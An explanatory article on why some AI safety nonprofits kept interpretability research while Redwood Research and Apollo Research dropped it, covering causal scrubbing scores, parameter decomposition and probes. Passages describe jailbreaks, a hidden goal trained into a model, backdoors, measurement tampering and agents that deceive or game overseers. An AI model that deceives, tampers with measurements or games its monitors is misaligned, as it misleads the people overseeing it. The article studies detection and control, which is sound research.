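# Why some AI safety nonprofits stayed with interpretability while others left

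## Which safety nonprofits kept, adopted or dropped interpretability?

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Since about 2021, several nonprofits concerned with AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, have made it a main line of work. Two of them, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, later stopped. Timaeus and Transluce opened after Redwood had lost confidence in interpretability, but still made it their focus. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers training language models for anyone to use, later took up interpretability. FAR.AI keeps it as one of several research areas.

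It is hard to work out what the two nonprofits that left interpretability have in common, because some of the six are difficult to classify. Even a clear classification would prove very little with only six organisations.

### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns a prompt into an answer by simple arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that researchers can see all of these numbers. They are the model's parameters, the billions of values that training leaves behind, and its activations, the values the model computes while processing an input. At first, though, researchers cannot tell what the numbers mean, because training repeatedly nudges the parameters towards better outputs and does not reward a layout that people can follow.

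When Transluce launched, it released a tool that finds the neurons (single units in the network) that respond most strongly to a prompt and groups them by apparent subject. In a comment under the lab's founding letter, a reader described using it after asking Llama, Meta's downloadable language model, how many rs there are in "berry". Llama answered zero. The active neurons included clusters related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is a common abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

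This is one person's anecdote about one word, but most interpretability research follows the same steps. Researchers look at a model's internals, guess what some part of them is doing, intervene on that part, and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. The rupee neurons evidently contributed to the mistake, but they may not be the whole cause, and the exercise doesn't show how Llama counts letters when it counts them correctly.

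To find that out, a researcher would have to trace the path from the letters in the prompt to the number in the answer. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer such computations. Redwood produced a well-known example, a paper on how a language model works out which of the people named in a sentence is the recipient of an action. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Shlegeris's contribution was to urge the paper's lead researcher to find "the biggest circuit ever".

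Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can name. One of Nanda's favourite demonstrations is an exercise that Sam Marks and others ran at Anthropic. They trained a hidden goal into a language model and set several teams to find it, some with an SAE and some without. Most teams eventually succeeded. A team with the SAE won so easily that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

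A probe is a cruder tool that needs fewer resources. It is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether the user has asked for something harmful. Nanda's team tested probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with a request it should refuse. The jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing, but a probe could still detect from the activations that the request was harmful. Nanda accepted a detection figure of 99.9 per cent as technically true but warned that people would find it more impressive than they should.

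SAEs and probes are white-box methods, meaning they use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Researchers judge a new method against a baseline, the simplest method that does the same job, and that baseline is often a black-box method. For the "berry" mistake, an obvious baseline is to ask the model to write the word out letter by letter and then count. If that works, studying the neurons may still have taught researchers something about Llama, but getting the right answer didn't require it. A white-box method can also be a baseline. Nanda's jailbreak experiment was part of an investigation that compared SAEs with simpler techniques, including probes.

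### A rule for sorting the organisations

This section counts an organisation as doing interpretability only if it has a named interpretability research programme with its own staff and publications. Many safety groups look at model internals occasionally, but training one probe for one paper does not qualify. Continued use of probes doesn't qualify either, since a group may keep using them long after it has given up on explaining networks. The definition also excludes groups that only mention interpretability in a mission statement, which requires no staff, or that have announced a plan but published no papers from it.

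Stayers are organisations that started an interpretability programme and kept it. Adopters began with a different focus and added a programme later, and leavers had one and ended it. The comparison covers only organisations that were nonprofits when they made the choice, which excludes Conjecture and Goodfire, venture-funded companies that have employed some of the same researchers.

| Organisation | Founding date | Legal form | Entry or exit | Status in late 2026 |
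|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Nonprofit | Entry late 2021, exit early 2023 | Leaver: works on AI control, tests for strategic deception, and advice to labs and governments |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 | Project under a fiscal sponsor; US nonprofit status from late 2024; public benefit corporation from 2026 | Entry 2023, exit during 2025 | Leaver: works on scheming, governance and a monitoring product |
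| Timaeus | October 2023 | Nonprofit | Entry at founding | Stayer, but its leaders and researchers have joined a larger nonprofit, Resolution |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Nonprofit | Entry at founding | Stayer, though it now advertises behavioural evaluations as its speciality |
| EleutherAI | July 2020 | Volunteer collective; nonprofit from early 2023 | Entry about 2023 | Adopter: the work continues inside a broader science group |
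| FAR.AI | 2022 | Nonprofit | Entry by January 2025 | Provisional stayer: one strand in a portfolio |

Redwood, the easiest nonprofit to classify, adopted interpretability and later dropped it. Its founding date is slightly uncertain, but Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, citing ProPublica, puts its tax exemption in September 2021. The rest of this history comes from Shlegeris and Greenblatt. In late 2021 Redwood split its research in two. One half continued an earlier project on making models robust to attack, and the other took up interpretability. By December 2022 Shlegeris doubted that interpretability deserved so much of the organisation's effort. Redwood kept working on model internals into the first half of 2023, but by then it was looking for problems on which internals would beat black-box methods, so early 2023 is a fairer exit date than December 2022. Redwood Research now lists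 its focus areas as control (ways to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it works against its developers), demonstrations of strategic deception, and consulting.

Apollo comfortably passes the rule for counting as an interpretability group, although it also did evaluations, tests of what AI systems can and will do, from the start. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) calls it "an evaluation organization", but it also had an interpretability team. GreaterWrong's *Apollo Research (org)*, an index of forum posts, includes that team's list of more than 45 project ideas from July 2024. By that December the team had three projects running: a new way of splitting a network's parameters into simple parts, white-box detection of deception, and a proposal to a large donor for supporting the whole field. Apollo's leaders hoped to make it the main centre for interpretability methods outside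 the big AI companies.

Apollo seems to have stopped working on interpretability during 2025, though the date is an inference. The newest Apollo papers in GreaterWrong's *Lee Sharkey*, an index of posts by the team's leader, date from January 2025, and a post about probes appeared under Apollo's heading that April. Sharkey then moved to Goodfire, where, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, his team has continued its interpretability work on splitting up parameters. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the organisation's present programme as a science of scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), policy advice, and a tool for monitoring AI agents.

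Apollo is now a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but writes a public purpose into its charter, so it is no longer a nonprofit in the ordinary sense. It was not quite a nonprofit for most of its first 18 months either, because it operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that takes legal and financial responsibility for a project. It gained its own US nonprofit status only in the last quarter of 2024. Apollo is included in this comparison because it converted after its interpretability programme had ended.

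For two and a half years, Timaeus looked like the purest case of a nonprofit committed to interpretability. In its first progress update, a few months after it was announced in October 2023, Timaeus had a team of six and expected to spend most of its research effort through 2024 on developmental interpretability, its programme for explaining a network by studying how its structure forms during training. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a new nonprofit called Sequent, which has since become Resolution. The founders named five research areas as examples of what excites them, and none is called interpretability. Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Timaeus's work, appears under "learning theory".

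Timaeus seems to have stayed with interpretability, although from mid-2026 its choices are no longer separate from Resolution's. Strictly speaking, its developmental interpretability programme has been absorbed into something wider. But its people took the mathematics with them, and Timaeus still lists developmental interpretability as an interest on its page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This is unlike Redwood's change of mind.

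Transluce presents the opposite difficulty, because it clearly does interpretability research but its description of itself has changed. *Jacob Steinhardt*, SCAI's profile of Transluce's chief executive, dates the lab's launch to October 2024 and describes tools for interpreting the internal workings of AI systems. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), all at Transluce, trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Yet Transluce's job advertisement *AI Behavior Engineer* presents the lab as a specialist in behavioural evaluations, much as Apollo described itself in December 2024. Transluce still meets the rule, which is based on programmes and papers.

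The part of the rule about staff is hard to apply to EleutherAI. The organisation began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, in the open. By its own account, it turned to questions about how models work as other organisations made large models easier to get, and its interpretability programme grew out of that shift. It now has 15 full-time and part-time staff, but employees, volunteers and outside collaborators are not sharply separated on its server, so it is hard to say who runs a given programme. None of its three current groups (Open Source AI, Science, and Safety) has interpretability in its name, but the science group studies how models' internal structures develop, and interpretability research comes first among EleutherAI's stated aims.

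The evidence is thinnest for FAR.AI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey, had a co-author from FAR.AI as well as authors from Apollo and EleutherAI, so FAR.AI was active in the field by January 2025 at the latest. It also files some of its publications under an interpretability heading. But Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher who had come from Apollo, left in February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile. Whether the remaining staff amount to an interpretability programme is a closer call than for any of the other five nonprofits.

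### The founding-date problem

The organisations that stayed with interpretability and those that left mostly did not weigh the same evidence at the same time. When Shlegeris had doubts in December 2022, Apollo, Timaeus and Transluce did not exist. EleutherAI was not yet a nonprofit, and it did not release Pythia, the suite of models with which it began to study training itself, until 2023. Only FAR.AI could have been weighing the same decision then.

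People who started an interpretability nonprofit in October 2023 were, almost by definition, not put off by the bad news. Anyone who was put off started something else, or nothing, and so doesn't appear as a case. Redwood was already working on interpretability, so the same doubts could make it count as a leaver. We should therefore expect the later organisations to look more committed than Redwood, even if their evidence was no better.

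We also can't assume that the later founders weighed Redwood's evidence and rejected it, because they could not have read some of it. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt agree that Greenblatt's work on small language models contributed heavily to Redwood's pessimism, and Greenblatt never published most of that work.

Interpretability work had also changed. Greenblatt took apart models of two to four layers, reading many examples of web text. By December 2024, Apollo Research described sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as the main way to break activations into features, and was already trying to replace it. Transluce began by using AI agents to do much of the explaining, on models with up to eight billion parameters and some larger ones. Someone who lost faith in Redwood's 2022 work could therefore still have faith in the work Transluce began in 2024.

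Finally, younger organisations have had less time to give up on interpretability. Redwood began to doubt it roughly a year after starting, and Apollo's programme lasted about two years. Timaeus ran for two years and eight months before Sequent launched, longer than either. Transluce reached two years in October 2026, about the length of Apollo's programme, so its persistence so far is weaker evidence than Timaeus's.

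Apollo left interpretability even though it started relatively late. It announced itself in May 2023, five months after Redwood's doubts and five months before Timaeus, so a late start, with newer methods and fewer illusions, was not enough to make a group stay.

### How little six cases can prove

If we accept this sorting, two of the six organisations left interpretability. If exactly two of the six share a trait that has nothing to do with leaving, the chance that they are the two that left is 1 in 15, or about 7 per cent, because there are 15 ways to choose two organisations from six.

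With two leavers among six organisations, no single trait can meet the standard of evidence that researchers in many sciences require, which is a probability of 1 in 20 or less that the result arose by luck. Even a trait that separated the leavers from the others perfectly would do so by luck 1 time in 15.

And nobody looks at a single trait. Organisations differ in size, location, main funder, founders' training, closeness to AI companies, and so on for as long as one cares to continue. If we check ten independent traits, each held by exactly two of the six, the chance that at least one of them matches the leavers is

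1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Testing ten independent traits therefore gives an even chance that at least one will perfectly match, by luck alone, which nonprofits stayed with interpretability and which left. Testing twenty raises the chance to about 75 per cent. Real traits are seldom independent, because an organisation's funder, location and founders' social circle tend to go together. This lowers the chance of finding any match, but it also means that several matches found together may count as only one.

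Matches like this are easy to find. Redwood Research and Apollo Research are the only two of the six with "Research" in the names they go by, which is not a plausible reason for leaving interpretability. Judged by the count alone, though, this match is as strong as a shared funder or a shared theory of how research makes AI safer. We should find those explanations more convincing, but the reason has to come from something other than the count.

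Any finding is weaker still because some organisations are hard to classify, and the choice can depend on how one reads a job advertisement. If we count Timaeus as having left when its people joined Resolution, there are three leavers, and a trait that picked out just Redwood and Apollo no longer fits. If we instead drop Transluce because it has become an evaluations group, five organisations remain, which makes ten possible pairs. A trait would then match the two leavers by chance 1 time in 10, and ten traits would produce at least one match about 65 per cent of the time.

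Documented reasons are better evidence than shared traits because they bear on how a decision was made. If two traits fit the organisations that left equally well, the fit can't show which one mattered, but a record of what people expected, what they found and what they did next sometimes can. Records also allow a comparison of Redwood in 2022 with Redwood in 2023, when the country, the legal form and many of the people were the same, whereas all of these differ between Redwood and EleutherAI. Records can also rule out an explanation. If an organisation dropped its programme while it had plenty of money for it, lack of money was not the reason, regardless of what the other five organisations did.

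Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence. Shlegeris and Greenblatt were looking back over several years, and people often remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. Shlegeris admits he doesn't know what he and his colleagues at Redwood were thinking when they chose interpretability. Documents from the time avoid this problem, but they may be slanted because many of them address funders. In December 2024, Apollo's leaders said they were "cautiously optimistic" about their new method in an update that also asked for donations, and the programme was gone within about a year.

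The most useful documents are those in which people commit to a position before the results are in, or at least make clear what would have counted against it. The first progress update from Timaeus comes fairly close. In it, Timaeus named the two main uncertainties behind its research, which were whether anyone could use singular learning theory on realistic networks and whether structure in networks forms in phase transitions (distinct changes of state during training). It then reported what four months of work had found on each. A reader in early 2024 could have worked out which findings ought to make Timaeus stop.

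## Why did Redwood Research and Apollo Research stop?

Redwood's leaders have explained at length why they gave up interpretability, while Apollo's have said almost nothing about their reasons. Redwood's account is also easier to check than most, because its researchers developed a method for grading explanations of neural networks and published the grades they gave their own work.

### How Redwood graded an explanation

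By 2022, researchers commonly tested an explanation by ablating (disabling) parts of the network. They either ablated the parts they thought were important and checked that performance fell, or ablated the parts they thought were unimportant and checked that it didn't. The details varied from paper to paper, so it was hard to tell whether one explanation was better than another. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Shlegeris, Greenblatt and six others, proposed a single procedure that could give almost any explanation of this kind a numerical score.

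The researcher first has to state the explanation exactly. They draw a diagram of the computation inside the model and a second, simpler diagram of what the model is doing if the explanation is right, then match each step in the simpler diagram to a part of the real network. If the explanation is right, any part without a match is irrelevant.

Redwood's example is a model that takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D determines whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, part C and the third number don't matter.

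The researcher then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right. Say the input is (5, 6, 7). If part A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, its activations on the input (8, 0, 4) should work just as well, because 8 is also greater than 3. So the researcher runs the model on (8, 0, 4) and copies A's activations into the original run. B's activations can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, picks replacements at random at every step, and makes all of them at once.

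Redwood's team replaced the activations of a part of the network with activations from other inputs, rather than with zeros, because the part may never output zero in normal use. Setting it to zero could make the network fail just because it was in an unfamiliar state, even if the part carried no useful information. Activations from another input stay within the normal range but are unrelated to the input being tested.

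Finally, the researcher measures the loss, a score for how bad the model's predictions are, averaged over many runs. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. Redwood's team reported the result as a percentage:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − model's loss)

The random loss is the loss the model would have if someone shuffled the correct answers among the inputs. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0, the random loss is 4.0, and the loss after scrubbing is 3.6. The intact model's loss is 1.0 below the random loss and the scrubbed model's is only 0.4 below it, so the explanation recovers 40 per cent of the difference. The other 60 per cent depends on something the explanation left out or got wrong.

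An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the procedure can't show which one the network is tracking. An explanation can also score too highly if it leaves out a part of the network that suppresses another part. A low score is more informative because it means that information the researcher had dismissed was affecting the output.

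### What the explanations scored

One of the first tests was on a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that classified strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood's researchers had already analyzed this model. They thought that two of its attention heads, units that move information between positions in a text, checked that the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third head checked that the brackets nested properly.

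The explanation recovered 88 per cent of the loss when the researchers spelled out how the first two heads got their information, 84 per cent when they spelled out the third head instead, and 72 per cent when they included all these details. More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they permit more replacements and so have more chances to be wrong.

The 72 per cent score makes the scrubbed model look better than it was, because the random baseline is so poor. Shuffling the answers turns a confident model's predictions into confident mistakes, which gives a much higher loss than predicting the same probability for every string. About 26 per cent of the test strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have had a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model that recovered 72 per cent did worse than that, with a loss of 1.22, while the intact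 model's loss was 0.0003.

Redwood's team also tested induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. This was one of the field's best-known findings, but the simple account of how the heads work recovered only 35 per cent of the loss in a two-layer language model. The researchers then revised the account, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads) instead of one, and by letting information reach the heads by additional routes. The score rose to 86 per cent, partly because the revised account ruled out less. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the more detailed write-up, gives the improved score as 89 per cent and acknowledges that the final hypothesis was not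 fully specific or fully understandable to people.

The third explanation was the circuit for finding the recipient of an action, which had been Redwood's best-known result. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to". They attributed the right answer, "Anna", to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. To test this, they held everything outside the circuit at its average value, and the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the right name over the wrong one.

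Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the same circuit. In a first experiment, which left all the layers between the attention heads running normally, the model kept 50 per cent of its preference. It kept 22 per cent in a stricter experiment that also limited how information could travel through those layers. The results varied widely from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

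Causal scrubbing is a harsher test than the original, because copying activations from another sentence does more damage than using an average, and because it checks the individual paths between heads as well as the heads. The drop from 87 to 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the original test was wrong. Variengien still thought that the circuit was probably one of the best small descriptions of what GPT-2 small was doing, but also that many other paths mattered and that nobody had a short way of describing them.

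In the conversation Redwood Research published in January 2026, Shlegeris recalls that the scores shook the team. They had thought their explanations were good, "but actually these just do not look good at all." One of the researchers was less sure at the time what the scores meant. Commenting under the causal scrubbing post a few months after it came out, this researcher wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers. A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but a score of 20 or 50 per cent might mean that it was good enough for safety work or that it was useless.

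The low scores gave Redwood a reason to doubt its explanations, but they didn't show that interpretability was hopeless. Some explanations also passed. Another commenter applied the same kind of test to a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock) and found that it held up quite well, though this was a toy network with a single well-defined task.

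Greenblatt later argued that even scores much higher than Redwood's might not be enough. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how much of a model's performance an explanation needs to cover in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Measured from a crude baseline, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, because both have learned basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation could therefore recover 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than GPT-2. Greenblatt's rough threshold was 99 per cent. The debate also included the counter-argument that the differences that matter for safety may be concentrated in a few places, so a partial explanation that covered those places would still be useful.

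### How small models choose "is" or "was"

Greenblatt studied how small language models predict whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". Most of this work is unpublished, but he and Shlegeris describe it in the Redwood Research conversation.

Greenblatt rewrote a model as a sum of terms. The first-order terms capture how individual words affect the prediction. "Yesterday", for instance, might favour "was" wherever it appears. Higher-order terms capture effects that depend on combinations of words. If a few terms with plain meanings had accounted for most of the prediction, Greenblatt could have written down an explanation of it.

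Greenblatt found that the models used many small rules. For example, they gave a word a little more weight if it began with a capital letter, then subtracted a correction for something else. The first-order terms added up the evidence from single words, the second-order terms adjusted the total, and the third-order terms adjusted it again. He couldn't find a short way to describe the rules, and he saw no obvious way to reproduce the models' predictions except by training another model. Shlegeris's main lesson from the work was that what models do is "cursed and complicated."

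According to Shlegeris, this research was unusual because Greenblatt hadn't picked an easy target. Choosing between "is" and "was" accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, and almost any clue in a text can bear on the choice. Most interpretability researchers start with a behaviour that looks easy to explain. Greenblatt thinks they then make the task easier again by looking for the parts of the network they can understand rather than those with the largest effect.

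This can lead researchers to mistake one part of a mechanism for the whole. If intervening on part of a model changes its behaviour, that shows only that the part contributes to the behaviour, as with Llama's rupee neurons. Greenblatt suspects that many behaviours also depend on a long tail of other small mechanisms.

His results are still weak evidence about other models. He got furthest with networks specially designed to make the mathematics easier, and calculating the higher-order terms efficiently took a lot of engineering. He says he did many things that were "kind of dumb", and that he wasn't sure the terms were the right units of analysis. Bigger models mostly don't seem to him easier to understand, but he accepts that the findings may not carry over. Without the unpublished work, outsiders can't judge how much of the mess was in the models and how much came from the way he divided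 them up.

### Why Redwood gave up its programme

In December 2022, Redwood was running a bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability. Shlegeris spent part of the participants' week off trying to work out whether the field still made sense to him, and came away much more pessimistic about it. The causal scrubbing post from the end of that year shows little of this pessimism. It says the team was still "excited about causal scrubbing" and expected to use it heavily in future mechanistic work.

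Greenblatt remembers that he and others had become pessimistic before the bootcamp started. They didn't feel they had advanced the field, and they had come to think the field hadn't got very far. Published papers had given him the impression that researchers understood models better than they did. He felt misled, although he allows that he and his colleagues may have read the papers carelessly.

They then asked what interpretability was for. In the Redwood Research conversation, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe looking for safety problems that nobody could solve without using a model's internals. Even when they found one, the obvious first project usually didn't involve producing an explanation people could understand. Greenblatt recalls that there was very often an easier way to achieve any specific goal.

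Suppose a company wants to know when its model is about to sabotage code. An explanation of how the model plans sabotage might help, but a probe that raised an alarm at the right moments could be enough. Having a second model read the code might also work. To justify the work of producing a full explanation, a researcher would need to show that it catches sabotage the simpler methods miss.

Redwood spent much of the first half of 2023 looking for tasks on which internals would have that kind of advantage. One project studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. The team started with complicated detection methods, some related to causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple baselines worked better. Greenblatt regrets that they took so long to notice.

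The team also built a benchmark for measurement tampering, where an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are meant to measure. Greenblatt had expected to improve on the first methods they tried, but very simple ones worked best here as well. He still thinks the benchmark was well motivated. The weak models of the time made the work harder, and finding suitable tasks took much longer than he had expected.

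Redwood had two different reasons for leaving. The scrubbing scores and the "is" or "was" work suggested that it couldn't produce good explanations, and the search for applications suggested that it often wouldn't need them. A better method might have solved the first problem, but even a perfectly accurate explanation would have been of little use if a simple classifier did the same job. Causal scrubbing alone therefore doesn't explain Redwood's exit, although Shlegeris gives it a large share of the credit. In a later review under the post, he wrote that its negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months afterwards, and that he was glad of it.

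The baseline results are also limited, because they came from a handful of projects on models that were weak even then, and Shlegeris now thinks the team chose settings that were too strange and abstract. Redwood had trouble finding a task on which its more complicated methods beat the baselines, but such a task may have existed.

Redwood then turned to AI control, after its leaders asked what a company should do if it had to use powerful and possibly hostile models straight away.

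Shlegeris and Greenblatt later judged their own decision more harshly than they judged the field. Both say that Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all, and Shlegeris would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI would develop and what a safety plan should look like. If Redwood was going to work on interpretability anyway, he thinks the team should have acted like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things, testing simple guesses with simple methods, and reporting what they saw, instead of spending so long on new techniques.

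Shlegeris also says he now believes that interpretability may be worth doing for reasons other than the original one. Greenblatt sees promise in training one model to decode another's activations, which doesn't require a step-by-step account of the computation. He also points to exercises such as the one at Anthropic in which teams searched for a model's hidden goal. Noticing that a particular feature was active helped them, and they didn't have to explain the whole circuit. But he suspects that weaker tools would also have worked in those cases.

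Causal scrubbing led few other researchers to follow Redwood out of the field. Shlegeris wrote in his review that the negative results hadn't much influenced other people's work. The method is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to use it. He also admitted that Redwood failed to persuade many people that a low score meant an explanation was seriously wrong. Some researchers later moved closer to Redwood's view for other reasons, including Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes that team's shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

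### Apollo's attempt to find better parts

Apollo's researchers were also dissatisfied with existing methods, particularly sparse autoencoders, but they first responded by building a new method. Lucius Bushnaq, who became one of its main contributors, explained the problem with sparse autoencoders in a comment on the debate between Greenblatt and colleagues.

Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into fifty numbers for properties like size, furriness and tail length. The remaining layers use only those numbers to draw the picture. A large SAE trained on these later layers might well find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, because giraffes and elephants are common in the data. But the layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. To understand how the model draws, researchers would need to find the fifty numbers,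 and the SAE's animal features could mislead them.

Other researchers challenged this in the same discussion. One pointed out that a language model does thousands of unrelated tasks but only a few at a time, so a method that looks for rarely active features suits it much better than a machine that only draws animals. Sam Marks reported a partial test in which he and his collaborators trained SAEs on a small language model, then scrambled the model's parameters and trained SAEs on it again. Most features from the scrambled model had no obvious meaning, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token. So the original SAEs were picking up something the network had learned, as well as patterns in the text. The test doesn't settle Bushnaq's question of whether the network itself computes with these features.

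Apollo's answer was to stop starting from activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting up a network's parameters directly. They treated all the parameters as one long list of numbers, θ, and looked for a set of components, each a list of the same length, that add up to it:

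θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

There are endless ways to split a list of numbers like this, so the method needs rules for choosing a good split. It starts with random components and trains them with three penalties. The first applies if the components don't add up to the original parameters. The second applies if the network needs too many components at a time. For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributed to the output, runs the network with only the few that contributed most, and penalises any difference from the original output. The third applies to components that spread across more layers, or use more independent directions within a layer, than they need to.

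Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The knowledge may be spread over many neurons in several layers, so a single neuron or layer is the wrong place to look for it. A component can include small parts of many neurons and layers. If the method works, removing the component for that fact should change the network's output only when the input requires the fact.

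They tested the method on three toy networks for which they knew, or had good reason to think they knew, the right answer. The first had to squeeze several features through a space with fewer dimensions than features, which forces a network to store them in overlapping form. This is called superposition, and it is one reason single neurons are hard to read. One version squeezed five features into two dimensions, and the other squeezed 40 into ten.

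The method found a component for each feature. The components' directions scored 0.998 for similarity to the features in the small version and 0.996 in the large one, where 1 means identical, but their magnitudes were only about 89 and 94 per cent of the correct values. Standard ways of breaking up a matrix could have found at most two components in the small version and ten in the large one, so they couldn't have recovered all the features. But the small version was brittle, and the researchers had to change how they estimated the contributions to get it to work.

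The second network had 50 neurons and had to compute 100 functions, one for each input. Each function doubled a positive number and left a negative one unchanged. Braun and colleagues gave the method 130 components, because some stop responding to any input during training. They found components that matched each of the 100 functions, even though the functions shared neurons.

To check this, they borrowed an idea from Redwood's causal scrubbing. They removed half of the components at random but kept the ones that the current input needed, and the output barely changed. When they removed the needed components as well, the error rose sharply. But some components had partly taken on a second function, so removing them did damage that a clean division would have avoided.

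In the third test, they split the 50 neurons equally between two layers so that each function could run through both. The method again found components that matched the functions, but with more flaws, and more components handled two functions instead of one.

These are good results for a new method. Redwood had explanations of small models and a test on which those explanations scored poorly. Apollo had a method that could find the right answer by itself when the researchers already knew what it was. But researchers don't have a known answer to check against in a language model, and none of the three networks processed language. The method also needs a lot of compute, because it has to trace every output back through the network separately to estimate each component's contribution. The toy networks had at most 100 outputs, but a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary, usually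 tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues listed the amount of compute and the method's sensitivity to its settings among the problems they still had to solve.

### Apollo's probes for deception

Apollo was also working on a more practical use of model internals. In its December 2024 update, it described a project that tested several white-box techniques for detecting deception by agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. The researchers wanted to know whether simple probes could detect different kinds of deception and whether they would still work in realistic settings.

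Researchers need examples of both honesty and deception to train a probe like this, and clear examples of deception are often artificial. A probe that does well on them may have learned to recognise role-play or a certain style of prompt, and could miss an agent that quietly misreports its work. Apollo's researchers were therefore especially interested in how well the probes would work on agents.

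Their preliminary finding was that probes could be one useful layer of defence among several but were not reliable enough to use alone. In a hypothetical case where a probe misses 30 per cent of deceptive actions and a monitor that reads the agent's output misses 20 per cent, the two together will miss only 6 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to fail on the same cases, they will miss more.

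A probe doesn't explain how a model deceives, and it is much closer to the simple methods Redwood had come to prefer than to parameter decomposition. By the end of 2024, Apollo's probes worked on language models, within limits, while parameter decomposition, which might some day explain a network, worked only on toy models.

### How Apollo's programme ended

Neither result seems to have discouraged Apollo's leaders at the time. In the same update, they argued that better methods had usually come before better applications, and that most interpretability research followed directions the big AI companies had chosen. Apollo therefore wanted to become a centre outside those companies for improving the methods and finding their flaws. It planned to expand its interpretability team and take on a wider range of projects, and it hoped that evaluations using model internals would eventually become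 a required part of safety testing.

The parameter decomposition paper came out the following month. Its contact at Apollo was Lee Sharkey, who led the interpretability team and had signed the December update as chief strategy officer. He then left for Goodfire in 2025. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the paper's three core contributors, also left Apollo.

By January 2026, Apollo's public plans no longer included interpretability. When Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, it promised to invest more in research, evaluations and governance, and to create a team to build safety products. It also suggested that the old nonprofit might spend its remaining money on areas such as evaluations, the science of scheming, and policy on losing control of AI systems.

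Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives more detailed plans, which also don't include an interpretability team. The researchers working on scheming study whether future models will have harmful goals by default and whether training against those goals will fail. Apollo was hiring for scheming research and monitoring, and expected to hire for governance later in the year.

The May update explains that Apollo had made evaluations its second priority within scheming research because testing today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. It gives no similar explanation for interpretability. It even raises a problem that white-box methods might help with, which is how to detect a model that is gaming its overseers when its written reasoning becomes harder to read and trust.

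Apollo doesn't appear to have given a public reason for ending the programme. Sharkey's departure may have ended it, or he may have left because it was already ending, and the published record doesn't show which. Redwood's leaders decided interpretability was a mistake, but there is no sign that Apollo's did. Rob Wiblin interviewed Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, about scheming, and Wiblin's summary included interpretability research among the approaches that the problem urgently needs.

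## Why did Timaeus stay with interpretability?

Redwood and Apollo started by trying to reverse-engineer trained networks, whereas Timaeus started with a mathematical theory of learning. It first wanted to know whether anyone could measure the theory's central quantity in a real network. By early 2024 its researchers thought they could, and they had evidence that changes in this quantity showed when new structure was forming inside a network. They gave these results as their main reason for continuing, but the programme soon expanded well beyond what they had tested.

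### Many settings, one behaviour

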